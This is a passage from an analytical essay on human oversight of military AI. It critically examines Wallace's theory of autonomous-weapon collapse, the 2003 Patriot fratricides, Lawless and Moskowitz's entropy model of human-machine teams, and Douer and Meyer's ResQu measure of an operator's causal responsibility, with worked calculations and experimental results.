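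The tempo alone therefore does not show that anyone spent 86 seconds on a target. Staff may have studied many of the targets for months before the war, in which case the figure measures the speed of attack, not of review. One decision may also have covered several targets at the same base. The tempo also does not show how much of the work Maven did or how many of the strikes were mistakes. Extra time would not help a reviewer who had only old information, and press reports partly blame outdated intelligence for a strike on a school in Minab.

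But the calculation does show that when an armed force states that a person reviewed every target, an investigator should ask how many reviewers there were and how many hours they worked. Those figures set an upper limit on the average time spent on each target. For example, ten teams could not have spent an hour on each of 1,000 targets in one day.

### Wallace's theory of sudden collapse

Rodrick Wallace, a researcher at the New York State Psychiatric Institute, thinks sudden collapse is a worse danger for weapons than gradual decline. According to *Canonical instabilities of autonomous weapons under fog-of-war constraints*, a fully autonomous weapon that receives too little information about its surroundings will collapse suddenly into a state in which "all possible targets are enemies". In *How AI founders on adversarial landscapes of fog and friction* (2022), Wallace extends the warning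 to every present and future AI system facing a sophisticated opponent.

The theory starts from the data-rate theorem, which Wallace usually illustrates with a car driven at night along a twisting road full of potholes. The road produces surprises at a rate that depends on the car's speed, and the driver must receive steering information at a higher rate. If the headlights fail, the car cannot stay on the road at high speed. Wallace treats all thinking, whether by people, institutions or machines, as an unstable process that needs control information in the same way.

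To get from cars to thinking, Wallace, Leonova and Gochhait (2022), in *On the Inherent Instability of Biocognition*, use a second result from information theory, the rate-distortion theorem. Let $D$ be the average mismatch between what a controller orders and what happens. The theorem gives the smallest channel capacity $R(D)$ that can keep the mismatch down to $D$. For a standard noisy channel, each additional bit cuts $D$, which measures squared error, to a quarter. Wallace and colleagues then treat information formally as a kind of energy and assume that mismatch spreads much as heat does. For this channel their equation becomes

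$$\frac{dD}{dt} = \frac{\mu}{2D\ln 2} - M(H)$$

Here $\mu$ sets how fast the mismatch spreads, and $M(H)$ is the control effort possible when control information arrives at rate $H$. The mismatch settles at $D = \mu/(2M\ln 2)$, where the two terms balance. Halving the control effort doubles the mismatch, so control declines steadily without a sudden collapse.

A threshold appears once Wallace and colleagues add random disturbances that grow in proportion to the mismatch. With $\mu = 1$ and disturbances of strength $\Omega$, their condition for a stable variance is

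$$M(H) = \frac{\Omega^2}{2}D + \frac{1}{2D\ln 2} \ge \frac{\Omega}{\sqrt{\ln 2}} \approx 1.2\,\Omega$$

If the control effort falls below about $1.2\,\Omega$, no value of $D$ satisfies the condition. The sudden failure therefore depends on how the disturbances behave. In *Innate and Adaptive Regulation of Cognition*, Wallace (2024) accepts that a system with a critical level of mismatch can fail abruptly, and that other systems "may degrade more gracefully". Wallace and colleagues' more elaborate versions predict abrupt changes like the freezing of water, but they describe one of the approximations behind these versions as "very crude".

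### From steering to recognising enemies

Applying linear control theory to cognition is an analogy, and a fairly weak one for target recognition. In a linear system, the same theorem covers small and large errors. In nonlinear systems, according to *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019), keeping a system at one point, keeping it within a region and bringing it back from anywhere are fundamentally different problems. Nair, Evans and colleagues looked for minimum data rates for nonlinear systems in *Feedback Data Rates for Nonlinear Systems*, but only for systems that change smoothly and without randomness, and whose state the controller can observe completely. A classifier that switches from "harmless" to "hostile" doesn't change smoothly, and in the fog of war nobody can observe the state completely.

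Target recognition is also not obviously unstable. If software misclassifies one airliner as a missile, the error does not grow before the next airliner appears. Errors could grow if the weapon's shots provoked return fire and the software counted that fire as evidence that everyone nearby was hostile, but an analyst would have to show that such a feedback loop existed.

Even if poor information did make a weapon fail, why would it treat everything as an enemy and not everything as harmless? Suppose that 2% of approaching objects are missiles, and a ship's owner considers a missed missile 100 times as bad as a wrongful shot. A weapon following these values should fire whenever the odds that an object is a missile exceed 1 to 100. Its classifier is right with probability $q$ about either kind of object. For an object that the classifier labels harmless, the odds of a missile are

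$$\frac{0.02}{0.98}\times\frac{1-q}{q}$$

At an accuracy of 68%, these odds are just below 1 to 100, and the weapon fires only at objects labelled "hostile", which include about a third of the harmless ones. At 67%, the odds rise above 1 to 100, and the weapon fires at everything.

A slight loss of accuracy can therefore produce the collapse that Wallace describes, and explaining it requires neither an unstable system nor an analogy with heat. Poor information makes a weapon fall back on a default, but that default depends on the values people chose and need not be "all possible targets are enemies". If the owner considered the two mistakes equally bad, the same weapon would stop firing altogether once its accuracy fell below 98%.

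Wallace's theory does not simply support putting people back in charge. *Canonical instabilities* begins from the fact that skilled human crews have repeatedly killed people on their own side. In the 2024 paper, Wallace finds that adding learned regulation to pre-programmed regulation makes a system much more robust, but the model represents this addition only as extra channel capacity, so a second computer that supplied the same capacity would do as well in the equations.

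### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The use of Patriot batteries in the 2003 invasion of Iraq offers a rough test of Wallace's account. The batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado in March and an American F/A-18 in April, killing three airmen. Many of the conditions Wallace describes were present, including automation, time pressure and poor information.

The British Ministry of Defence reported in 2004 that the battery's computer had classified the Tornado, from its flight path, as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The symbol on the screen showed it coming straight at the crew. The battery sent the electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado did not reply, probably because its equipment had failed. The crew's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so they could not get a wider picture of the airspace from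 headquarters. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

At 10 bits per second, a person can use about 600 bits in a minute. The crew had only a symbol and a missing reply, so they were limited by how little information they received rather than by how fast they could think. The inquiry judged that if they had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, which would have given them the information they lacked. But if the object had been a missile, waiting might have killed them.

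The F/A-18 case is closer to Wiener's warning, because the officer in charge had a working control but did not know what state the machine was in. As Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018), a Patriot unit's screens showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, and the officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. The system was in automatic mode, so the launchers fired once they were ready.

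Neither case looks like a collapse into treating everything as an enemy. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in an area with up to 60 Patriot units, which gave the batteries millions of opportunities to observe friendly planes. Two shootdowns in that many encounters suggest rare mistakes about particular objects. A collapse that ends after one target is hard to tell from an ordinary misclassification, though a defender of Wallace could argue that each battery did collapse for a moment. A proper test would reduce the information available to crews and software step by step and measure whether their rate of mistaken firing jumps.

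The two cases support the simpler claim that poor information makes such systems dangerous, although most theories would predict that. The Defense Science Board described Patriot's operation as largely automatic, with crews trained to trust the software, and recommended more operator involvement. More involvement would have helped the crew that shot down the Tornado only if they had also had a working link to headquarters or a safe way to wait.

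## When humans and machines count as a team

The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot's operators to be more involved, but a person can use a machine as a tool, work alongside it, or form a team with it. In a team, what each member does changes what the other does. A rifle is a tool. It fires when the soldier pulls the trigger, and never picks a target or holds back a shot based on something the soldier doesn't know. Two sentries who watch separate hills without a radio share a purpose but merely work side by side, because neither would act differently if the other fell asleep. A drone and its operator are a team in this sense if the drone's camera turns to wherever the operator points it and the operator points it somewhere new because of what it shows, whether or not the drone has intentions.

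A person and a machine can share a vehicle without working well as a team. In *The Interdependence of Autonomous Human-Machine Teams*, Lawless (2019) calls the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in March 2018 a poor teammate. According to Lawless, the car detected the pedestrian six seconds before impact but did not alert the operator. It called for braking 1.3 seconds before impact, but Uber's engineers had disconnected the emergency brakes to give a smoother ride. The operator saw the pedestrian one second before impact and braked one second after it.

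### Interdependence in bits

The joint entropy $H(X,Y)$ is the uncertainty about what two members do, taken together. If they act independently, it equals the sum of their separate entropies. If their actions are related, it is lower, and the shortfall is their mutual information:

$$H(X,Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - I(X;Y)$$

*Research on Division of Labor Decision and System Stability of Swarm Robots* uses mutual information to measure how much the decisions of robots in a swarm depend on one another.

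Suppose a helicopter pilot and a drone each patrol one of two roads every hour. Each is equally likely to be on either road, so each has an entropy of 1 bit. A truck appears on one of the roads at random.

| How they choose | Joint entropy | Mutual information | Chance that at least one is on the truck's road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 2 bits | 0 | 75% |
| Always different roads | 1 bit | 1 bit | 100% |
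| Always the same road | 1 bit | 1 bit | 50% |

Taking different roads is useful coordination and taking the same road is duplication, but both have the same entropies, so an analyst has to know the task to tell them apart.

A low joint entropy doesn't show that the members influence each other. If headquarters tosses a coin every hour to decide whether the pilot or the drone goes north, and sends the other south, their mutual information is still 1 bit, although neither would react if the other failed to turn up. Sending the pilot down the wrong road would show whether the drone responds.

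### The theory of Lawless and Moskowitz

William Lawless, of Paine College in Georgia, and Ira Moskowitz, a mathematician at the US Naval Research Laboratory, have developed a theory of teams based on entropy. *A Quantum-like Model of Interdependence for Embodied Human–Machine Teams* (Lawless, Moskowitz and Doctor, 2023) sets it out at length. A team produces structural entropy when its members fit together badly, for example because they quarrel or have the wrong roles. Its work produces a second kind of entropy, and more of this kind is better. Both draw on the same limited energy, so a team that uses less energy to hold itself together has more for its task. Lawless and colleagues compare this to hurricanes, the most powerful of which have the tightest structure around the smallest eyes.

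They write the trade-off as

$$\Delta S_{\text{structure}} \times \Delta S_{\text{performance}} \approx C$$

where each $\Delta$ is an uncertainty and $C$ is a constant. In the best team the structural term shrinks towards zero and the performance term grows without limit. In the worst, such as a couple going through a divorce, the reverse happens.

A redundant member is anyone beyond the minimum that the task requires. *The Physics of Teams* (Lawless, 2017) gives the example of a tenth player on a baseball field. The theory predicts that such members lower performance because they have no distinct role, respond less to the others and get in their way. Lawless compares this to waves that cancel each other out.

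The "quantum-like" mathematics is meant to describe teams that nobody can understand by studying the members one at a time. Two entangled particles can have a joint entropy of zero even though each has an entropy of 1 bit on its own. Recorded actions of people and machines cannot have this property, because the uncertainty about both members together is never less than the uncertainty about either one. Lawless and colleagues see a parallel to entanglement in a National Academies report, which found that a team's performance is "not decomposable to, or an aggregation of, individual performances". They call this property non-factorability, and Lawless's 2019 paper cites the difficulty of assigning blame in complex legal cases as an example. If it held strictly for weapon crews, no calculation could show how much an operator contributed to a strike.

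But ordinary probability can also produce results that nobody can divide between the parts, as with the air-defence gun and its secret code. Investigators can rerun an engagement in a simulator with a different operator and compare the results, which at least shows what that operator changed.

Lawless and colleagues say they want to borrow from quantum mechanics, "not to build a QM model". At present the physics is an analogy. The trade-off formula is modeled on the rule that a very short signal pulse must contain a wide range of frequencies. That rule can be proved because the pulse and its frequencies are two descriptions of one signal. Nobody has shown that a team's structure and performance are related in the same way. Lawless conceded in 2017 that critics could call this step "a mere analogy", but thought the findings on oil firms made it more credible.

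One of the equations also contradicts the mathematics it is based on. Lawless (2022), in *Interdependent Autonomous Human–Machine Systems*, writes that a failing team produces more entropy than the sum of its parts. In both ordinary information theory and quantum mechanics, the joint entropy of a system cannot exceed the sum of its parts' entropies. "Entropy" may mean something looser here, such as energy wasted on quarrels, but then the information formulas do not apply.

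### Oil firms, armies and scientists

The main comparison of oil firms is between Exxon, with 15.5 employees per thousand barrels of daily output, and the Chinese state company Sinopec, with 124.6. Lawless attributes the eightfold difference to redundant workers, and reports that firms from countries with freer economies had fewer of them. But both companies also refine and sell fuel, so the ratio also depends on how much of that work each does itself.

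Lawless then treated whole armed forces as teams. In a pilot study of 12 countries, chosen for convenience, those with freer economies tended to have smaller militaries relative to their economic output (a correlation of −0.78). The main study found a much closer relationship across 22 countries, where the gap between a country's economic freedom and a military index accounted for about 93% of the variation in the gap between its corruption and the same index. But because both gaps include the military index, they would tend to rise and fall together even if neither freedom nor corruption had anything to do with armies.

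Lawless describes the index as a country's world rank in military power, divided by its population and by its output per head. The published figure for China, 0.370, is its rank of 3 divided by 8.1 (thousand dollars per head), so population seems to have been left out of the calculation. The index does not count soldiers, so a country can look "redundant" because it is poor, even if its army has no surplus soldiers.

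The evidence on science teams is thinner. It rests largely on a 2015 report by Cummings that the best teams were the most interdependent. Lawless and colleagues themselves call the report anecdotal.

None of these studies involved a team with a machine in it. The Uber crash, which Lawless (2022) revisits in *Toward a Physics of Interdependence for Autonomous Human-Machine Systems*, did involve one, but a crash examined afterwards cannot test a prediction about team size. In Lawless (2026), *Toward tunable advantages of quantum-like teams*, the evidence still consists of case studies, national averages and correlations among ten large economies. One finding is that innovation is lower in countries where it takes longer to start a business. Lawless and Moskowitz (2025), in *An Entropy Approach to Interdependent Human–Machine Teams*, wrote that machines were "not yet competent with interdependent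 language and behavior". That judgement may soon be out of date, but trials are still lacking. A direct test would be to give crews of two, three and four the same machine and the same simulated raid, and count their mistakes.

Moskowitz has also studied teams without the quantum analogy. *Mutual Information and Multi-Agent Systems* (Moskowitz, Rogers and Russell, 2022) uses ordinary information theory to prove how combining agents changes the amount of information they can pass on. The result is narrower but rests on defined quantities.

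### When a second check is worth having

Engineers often add redundancy on purpose, and some of Lawless's best examples are second checks. One is a fighter jet that takes control when its pilot passes out in a hard turn. Another is a proposed system that would stop an airline copilot from deliberately crashing the plane, as happened on a Germanwings flight in 2015. On a normal flight, such a system is redundant, like a tenth player on a baseball team.

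Joint entropy can even favour the less useful checker. Of the two equally accurate operators who check the classifier's labels, one makes mistakes independently of the machine and agrees with it 74% of the time. The joint entropy of their answers is 1.83 bits. The other operator repeats all the machine's mistakes and agrees with it 90% of the time, with a joint entropy of 1.47 bits. By this measure the copying operator forms the more interdependent team, although only the independent operator's veto stops any wrongful attacks.

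Mutual information can express this independence too. Write $M$ for the machine's answer, $C$ for the checker's and $X$ for what the object really is. The ideal is

$$I(M;C\mid X) = 0$$

so that, once the truth is known, the machine's answer tells an analyst nothing more about the checker's. The two answers may still be closely related overall, because both depend on $X$.

Additional checkers quickly become less valuable if they share a source of error. Suppose software proposes 1,000 attacks, of which 50 are wrongful. Half of these come from an outdated map that every checker also uses, so no checker notices them. Each checker independently recognises 80% of the other wrongful attacks but also refuses 10% of the valid ones. An attack goes ahead only if every checker approves it.

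| Checkers | Wrongful attacks that go ahead | Valid attacks refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 |
| One | 30 | 95 |
| Two | 26 | about 181 |
| Three | about 25 | about 257 |

The first checker stops 20 wrongful attacks, along with about five valid attacks for each wrongful one. The second stops four wrongful attacks, along with about 21 valid attacks for each. With a new map and the ability to recognise 80% of the map errors as well, the second checker would stop 24 wrongful attacks.

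Checkers may also take less care when they know somebody else will look. If a careful person catches 80% of the wrongful attacks they could recognise, two people who each catch only 55% will together catch slightly fewer. This is the kind of free riding that Lawless and colleagues mean.

Extra members are therefore likely to lower performance when the task needs only one person to act, or when they repeat the same work from the same information. A second check is worth having when a mistake would have serious consequences, the checker has different evidence and there is time to use it. Waiting for a second approval could sink a ship that has seconds left before a missile hits, but an officer choosing a building to strike tomorrow usually has time for a second check.

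### Teammate, tool or handled animal

Moskowitz and colleagues describe people who work with automation as becoming less like operators and more like "equal-authority peers" of the machine. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes a less equal relationship, modelled on the one between soldiers and the combat dogs they handle. A dog may disobey and its mind is opaque, but a handler who has trained with it learns when it is likely to go wrong. Wood thinks people can come to trust an opaque AI system in the same way, through familiarity rather than a full explanation of how it works.

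The handler would therefore take part in the system's training, try to trick or break the system, and later help investigate its failures. In the field, an officer could order an attack, but the handler would have to judge whether using the system was lawful and halt the strike if it was not. Wood prefers this model to the popular image of a "centaur", with human and machine fused into one, because that image leaves out the possibility that the machine will do something its human partner did not intend.

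Familiarity with a weapon is a limited safeguard against rare failures. A weapon that fails on average once in 100 uses has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without failing. Its handler could feel confident after a year of practice without having seen this failure. A software update can also change a weapon's behaviour overnight, which is one reason to involve handlers in retraining, as Wood recommends.

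Wood acknowledges that machines differ from dogs in other ways. One fault can spread through a network to many weapons at once. It is also unclear how an AI system could show sincerity, as a dog can. Soldiers may also grow too attached to machines meant to be expendable. Wood cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot.

Wood does not consider present AI systems agents, but still wants handlers to view them as teammates rather than tools, because someone who sees an unpredictable system as a simple tool will not watch it closely enough. But people also defer to teammates, so a handler who treats a classifier as an experienced colleague may question its labels less. Only experiments could show whether this deference outweighs the closer monitoring.

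A more basic objection to the word "teammate" is that a machine cannot share a crew's awareness of danger because nothing is at stake for it. A gunner who sees a missile coming knows that people, including the gunner, may die, whereas the computer registers a track and a priority that somebody programmed. Lawless's 2026 paper comes close to this view when it calls interdependence with current physical systems "partial" because they are "mindless".

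The objection does not rule out machines and people sharing information. The jet that rescues its unconscious pilot responds to danger better than the pilot can at that moment. Nor can the objection rest on physical danger alone, since a drone pilot thousands of miles from the battlefield faces none. But that pilot can face a court martial and may have to live with having killed the wrong people. A machine can't answer for its actions in this way, even if it can detect a threat to the crew.

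Whether a human and a machine count as a team matters when something goes wrong. Suppose a drone's software mistakes a bus for a military lorry and the drone attacks it. If the drone is a tool, investigators ask whether the user used it carefully and whether the maker supplied a defective product. These are familiar questions, but a careful user may have had no reason to expect the software to make that mistake.

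Treating the drone as a teammate that shares blame, as members of a human crew do, can create a responsibility gap. Nobody can punish the software or make it pay compensation, so its share must fall on other people or on no one. Calling the drone a teammate only because its actions and the operator's affect each other does not create this gap, since the term then describes cause and effect and does not assign duties.

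Under Wood's model, the handler answers for the attack on the bus, much as a dog's handler answers for a bite. This gives one person a clear duty to prevent harm, but it is fair only if that person could have prevented it. If a faulty update makes 40 drones attack 40 buses on the same morning, 40 handlers could take the blame for an error that none of them introduced. Wood concludes from the risk of networked failures that such systems need closer ties to their handlers, but that risk is at least as good a reason to question whoever approved the update. A soldier who receives a finished system the day before a mission may also be called its handler without having the familiarity on which Wood bases the role.

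## Measuring the human's share in the decision to fire

Investigators need a way to measure an operator's contribution if they want to hold the operator accountable only for that contribution. Douer and Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, offer one in their responsibility quantification model (ResQu), published in its final form in 2020. The model covers only causal responsibility and expresses the human's share in a decision as a percentage.

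Suppose a machine labels each object it detects as "target" or "not a target", and an operator then decides whether to attack it. Write $Y$ for the label and $X$ for the decision. The human's share is

$$\text{Resp} = \frac{H(X|Y)}{H(X)} = 1 - \frac{I(X;Y)}{H(X)}$$

This is the fraction of the uncertainty about the decision that remains after an observer sees the label. The share is 0% if the label always determines what the operator does, and 100% if the label gives no information about the decision. For more complicated systems, Douer and Meyer replace $X$ with the action that the whole system carries out, and $Y$ with everything the machine measured, inferred and chose.

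For an example at even odds, suppose the machine labels half of all objects as targets and the operator follows each label 90% of the time. The operator then attacks half of the objects, so $H(X)$ is 1 bit. Someone who has seen the label still has one chance in ten of guessing the decision wrongly. As with the classifier that was right 90% of the time, this leaves about 0.47 bits, so the operator's share is 47%. The share changes quickly with small changes in behaviour:

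| How often the operator follows the label | Human's share |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
| 99% | 8% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 75% | 81% |
| 50% | 100% |

The share therefore differs from how often the operator overrules the machine. An operator who overrules one label in ten gets nearly half of the responsibility, because an observer who has seen the label is still quite unsure what will happen to any particular object.

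### Sensitivity and threshold

Douer and Meyer use signal detection theory to work out how often a sensible operator should follow the label. The theory separates how well an observer can tell two things apart from how readily the observer answers "yes".

A sensor might give every object a score, such as its heat. Targets tend to score higher than harmless objects, but the scores in each group follow a bell curve, and the two curves overlap. The observer's sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between the peaks of the curves, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit for a bell curve's spread). The observer calls an object a target if its score is above a threshold. With the threshold halfway between the peaks, an observer with a sensitivity of 1 is right about 69% of the objects in each group. This rises to 87% at a sensitivity of 2.3 and 93% at 3. Lowering the threshold catches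 more targets and wrongly marks more harmless objects, but doesn't change the observer's sensitivity.

The best threshold depends on how common targets are and how bad each mistake is. An observer should answer "target" when the score is at least $\beta$ times as likely to come from a target as from a harmless object, where

$$\beta = \frac{1-P}{P}\times k$$

$P$ is the proportion of objects that are targets, and $k$ is the cost of a wrongful attack divided by the cost of a missed target. In Douer and Meyer's main weapon example, 20% of objects are targets and $k$ is 2/3, so $\beta = 4 \times 2/3 \approx 2.7$. This value of $k$ treats a wrongful attack as less serious than a missed target, which is an odd choice for an argument about civilian deaths.

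The weapon in the model detects and classifies every object, then refers it to an operator, who can attack or hold fire regardless of the machine's label. The operator and the machine observe different properties of the object, such as its appearance and its radar reflection, and the operator knows how well the machine classifies objects. For example, suppose the machine has a sensitivity of 2, the operator has a sensitivity of 1, and 200 of the 1,000 objects that appear are targets.

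The machine marks 139 of the targets and 54 of the harmless objects. The operator now knows that a marked object is a target with a probability of 72%, and an unmarked one with a probability of about 8%. A rational operator therefore uses two thresholds. For marked objects $\beta$ falls to 0.26, so the operator attacks unless the object looks clearly harmless. For unmarked objects it rises to 8.1, so the operator attacks only if the object looks very much like a target. The decisions come out as follows:

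| Machine's label | Attacked | Left alone |
|---|---|---|
| "Target" | 178 | 15 |
| "Not a target" | 7 | 800 |

The operator attacks 185 of the 1,000 objects, which gives $H(X) \approx 0.69$ bits. Once the label is known, about 0.135 bits remain, so the operator's share is just under 20%.

This operator went against the label 22 times in 1,000. The 15 vetoes spared about 11 harmless objects and let four or five targets go, while the seven extra attacks struck harmless objects and targets in roughly equal numbers. Overall, wrongful attacks fell from 54 to 47. The 20% figure shows none of this and would be the same if the operator's interventions had made matters worse.

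### What the model predicts

Douer and Meyer ran this calculation for sensitivities between 0.6 and 3. The human's share drops below 20% once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and is close to zero once it is more than three times as sensitive. With the operator at 1 and the machine at 3, the share is about 2%. If the two are equally sensitive, the share is 40% to 60% when both are good and 60% to 80% when both are poor, because the operator has little reason to defer to a poor machine.

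They found that this pattern holds for other proportions of targets and other costs, as long as the machine's designers and the operator agree on them. The pattern therefore does not depend on the odd choice of costs. If a wrongful attack counts as ten times as bad as a missed target, the operator's share in the worked example falls further, to about 9%. The machine then marks only 42 of the 1,000 objects, nearly all correctly, so the operator has little to veto.

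The result changes when the designers and the operator value mistakes differently. If the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator, the operator's share is below 10% when their thresholds are similar, but between 40% and 50% when their values of $\beta$ differ more than tenfold. For example, if the designers mainly want to avoid missing a missile, they may set the machine to mark almost everything that flies as a target. The label then carries little information, and an operator who is more concerned about shooting down an airliner has to judge each object independently. The operator's share is higher in this case only because the machine is less useful to that operator.

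Douer and Meyer also found that operators "in" and "on" the loop have the same share if the analyst ignores time, because the same label and information lead to the same decision in both cases.

That equality depends on the operator always responding. Suppose the turret that proposes 100 shots, 80 at attackers and 20 at harmless people, also observes 900 other objects and never fires at them. An operator who judges every proposal correctly has a share of 18% in either arrangement. If the operator misses one proposal in ten, the share rises to 23% in the loop, where the turret holds its fire without approval, but falls to 17% on the loop, where it fires unless somebody stops it. Inattention therefore increases the measured responsibility of an operator in the loop, because each unanswered proposal makes it harder to predict from the label whether the turret will fire.

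Douer and Meyer conclude that a policy of keeping humans in the loop can be misleading, because an army could comply by employing people who have almost no effect on what its weapons do. They expect this to become more common as machines improve, and they warn that operators who notice how little they contribute may lose interest or interfere too much.

### Two experiments with rectangles

The model describes an ideal operator. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared its predictions with the behaviour of 60 students, most of them engineers. The students played factory quality inspectors. On each trial they saw a rectangle representing an item and had to decide whether it was defective or intact. Defective items were longer on average, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green light showed how an automatic classifier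 had judged the item.

The lengths overlapped heavily for half of the students, giving them a sensitivity of 1, and differed more clearly for the rest, giving them a sensitivity of 2.3. Every student worked with a weak classifier (sensitivity 1) and a strong one (2.3) for 100 trials each, the first 50 of which were practice. They gained a point for each correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

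| Student | Classifier | Predicted share | Measured share | Best possible joint sensitivity | Joint sensitivity achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.6 |

Three of the four predictions were reasonably close. The fourth was far off, because weak students with the strong classifier took on nearly four times the model's recommended share. Their sensitivity was 2.0, against 2.3 for the classifier alone, so they would have scored better by ignoring the rectangles and following the light. Their average thresholds imply that they overruled the classifier about one time in 10, compared with about one time in 60 for an ideal student.

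Douer and Meyer attribute this mainly to students overestimating their own ability, as people in earlier experiments had done, especially those who performed poorly. Inattention may also explain part of the gap. The formula counts any inconsistency as a human contribution, so a student whose attention wanders gets a higher measured share. Strong students with the weak classifier reached only 2.1, although the rectangles alone should have allowed them 2.3. The experiment had no trials without a classifier, so it cannot show how erratic the students would have been on their own.

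The second experiment tested the prediction about differing values. Thirty students, all with a sensitivity of 1, used two strong classifiers. One was set to weigh mistakes as the scoring system did. The other caught 99.6% of the defective items but also flagged 65% of the intact ones. The model predicted a human share of 12% with the first classifier and 73% with the second, and the measured shares were 43% and 85%. The students relied less on the classifier with different values, as the model predicts, but the large gap between predicted and measured shares from the first experiment appeared again.

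Psychologists distinguish compliance, which means acting when such a light gives an alarm, from reliance, which means carrying on when it doesn't. The alarmist classifier's red light was right only about half the time, and the students responded to it almost exactly as they should have. Its green light was right 99% of the time, but their average threshold implies that they overruled it about one time in seven.

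### Taking too much advice or too little

Under-reliance in the broader sense means rejecting machine advice that is right, and over-reliance means accepting advice that is wrong. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) treats the choice itself as a signal detection task, in which a person has to tell good advice from bad. Let $p_H$ be the accuracy of the person alone and $p_A$ that of the machine, with independent mistakes. Let $T$ be the chance that a person who is wrong accepts correct advice, and $F$ the chance that a person who is right accepts wrong advice. Together they are right with probability

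$$p_Hp_A + p_H(1-p_A)(1-F) + (1-p_H)p_AT$$

Suppose an operator alone is right 80% of the time and a machine is right 90% of the time. An operator who accepts all the machine's advice matches its 90% but is useless as a check. One who accepts half of the good advice and a fifth of the bad is right 87% of the time, which is worse than the machine alone, as happened with the weak students. One who accepts 90% of the good advice and 30% of the bad is right 94% of the time. A commander who orders operators to "trust the system more" raises both $T$ and $F$, which helps only if the gain from a higher $T$ exceeds the loss from a higher $F$.

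*Beyond AI advice* compares this with an arrangement in which the person and the machine decide separately and a second person breaks any tie. If each person is right 80% of the time, the final decision is right 93% of the time, and nobody has to judge the quality of advice. The calculation assumes that the two people's mistakes are also independent of each other.

Douer and Meyer's weapon example also depends on the assumption that, for any given object, the operator's errors are independent of the machine's. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) drops this assumption and models the person's and the AI's information as drawn from a common pool of cues. The AI's value then depends on how much it adds to what the person already knows, and on whether the person uses the addition well. By the same reasoning, if an operator can see nothing that the machine's label does not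 already reflect, an ideal operator's share is zero, even if the operator's own observations are accurate.

### Who seems responsible

After working with each classifier, the students in Douer and Meyer's experiments rated their own contribution from 1 to 7. Weak students gave themselves 2.5 with the strong classifier and 4.3 with the weak one, and strong students gave themselves 3.9 and 4.9. Across the six conditions of the two experiments, the average ratings correlated strongly with the measured shares (0.94). The measured shares correlated even more strongly with the predictions (0.98). One prediction was still off by 34 percentage points, which is possible because a high correlation requires two sets of figures to rise and fall together but not to match.

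The students' ratings depended more on how good they thought the classifier was than on what they had contributed. Most of the statements they rated were about how much they had used the light. Only one mentioned responsibility, and it was about whether someone else aided by the system "remains responsible for the classification process". Weak students gave this statement 4.3 for the strong classifier, which is slight agreement, although the human's share in that condition is 12% according to the model.

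*Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on civilian harm caused by military human-AI teams, suggests that operators may feel more responsible when they distrust automation and less when they defer to it. The students' ratings fit this. Operators' supervisors may see it differently, as a small study in a dairy illustrates.

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) calculates the share of responsibility held by an operator who monitors 30 milk containers. When a sensor signals that a container is empty, the operator presses a button to let in cleaning fluid. About once a month, a sensor fails and reports a full container as empty. Each container produces 4.8 correct alerts a day and about 0.001 false ones, so an alert is right 99.975% of the time.

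The operator also has a rough memory of which containers are full, and it is right about nine times in ten. But the alerts are so reliable that when one arrives and the operator believes the container still holds milk, the container is still empty with a probability of 99.8%. Walking over to check costs 750 shekels in lost production, while flushing a full container costs about 5,040. The expected cost is therefore 748 shekels for checking and 11 for pressing the button. The best policy is to obey every alert, which makes the operator's share exactly zero.

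The researchers then described to five people at the dairy a case in which an operator had obeyed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. A control-room operator thought the person in the case had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor held the person fully responsible, and the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker largely agreed. In another case, the operator suspected a false alert and went to check, but the alert was correct. Three of the five still held the operator responsible for the delay.

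Douer and colleagues call these answers anecdotal, and five people in one factory can't support a general claim. They compare the result with a known tendency to judge other people more harshly than oneself, but the students had rated another person's responsibility much like their own. The supervisor also had an argument that the model leaves out, which is that the operator could have called the shift supervisor, who in the story had filled that container half an hour earlier. The calculation assigns the operator zero responsibility because it counts only memory and a ladder as sources of information, not a phone call.

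*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports a larger gap between people and machines. In one version of its stories, an AI tells a person to make money and the person decides to do so by hacking banks. In another, the person gives the instruction and the AI decides to hack the banks. Participants judged the human to be more of a cause, and more to blame, than an AI in the same role. A ResQu calculation would treat two agents the same if their decisions followed the same pattern.

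### The coin-flipper and the expert

The formula gives strange results for two kinds of operator. An operator who ignores the screen and flips a coin for every object has a share of 100%, because the label provides no information about the decision and $H(X|Y) = H(X)$. An expert who studies each object without looking at the label, but always reaches the same conclusion as the machine, has a share of 0%, because the decision can be predicted exactly from the label.

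It would be perverse to call the coin-flipper's decisions meaningful human control, although the score is defensible in the narrow sense that the machine had no influence on who got attacked. The expert's score of zero is harder to defend, because the machine had no influence there either. Swapping the expert and the machine in the formula gives the machine a share of zero too. Once either one's choice is known, the other's adds no information, and ResQu counts all the information they share as the machine's.

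This affects ordinary operators too. Suppose that half of all objects are targets and the machine labels 90% of objects correctly. One operator never looks at the label and is right about every object. Another knows nothing about the objects and follows the label in all but a random 10% of cases. Both agree with the label 90% of the time and get a share of 47%, even though the first makes every decision alone. The second is right 82% of the time and would be right 90% of the time by always following the label.

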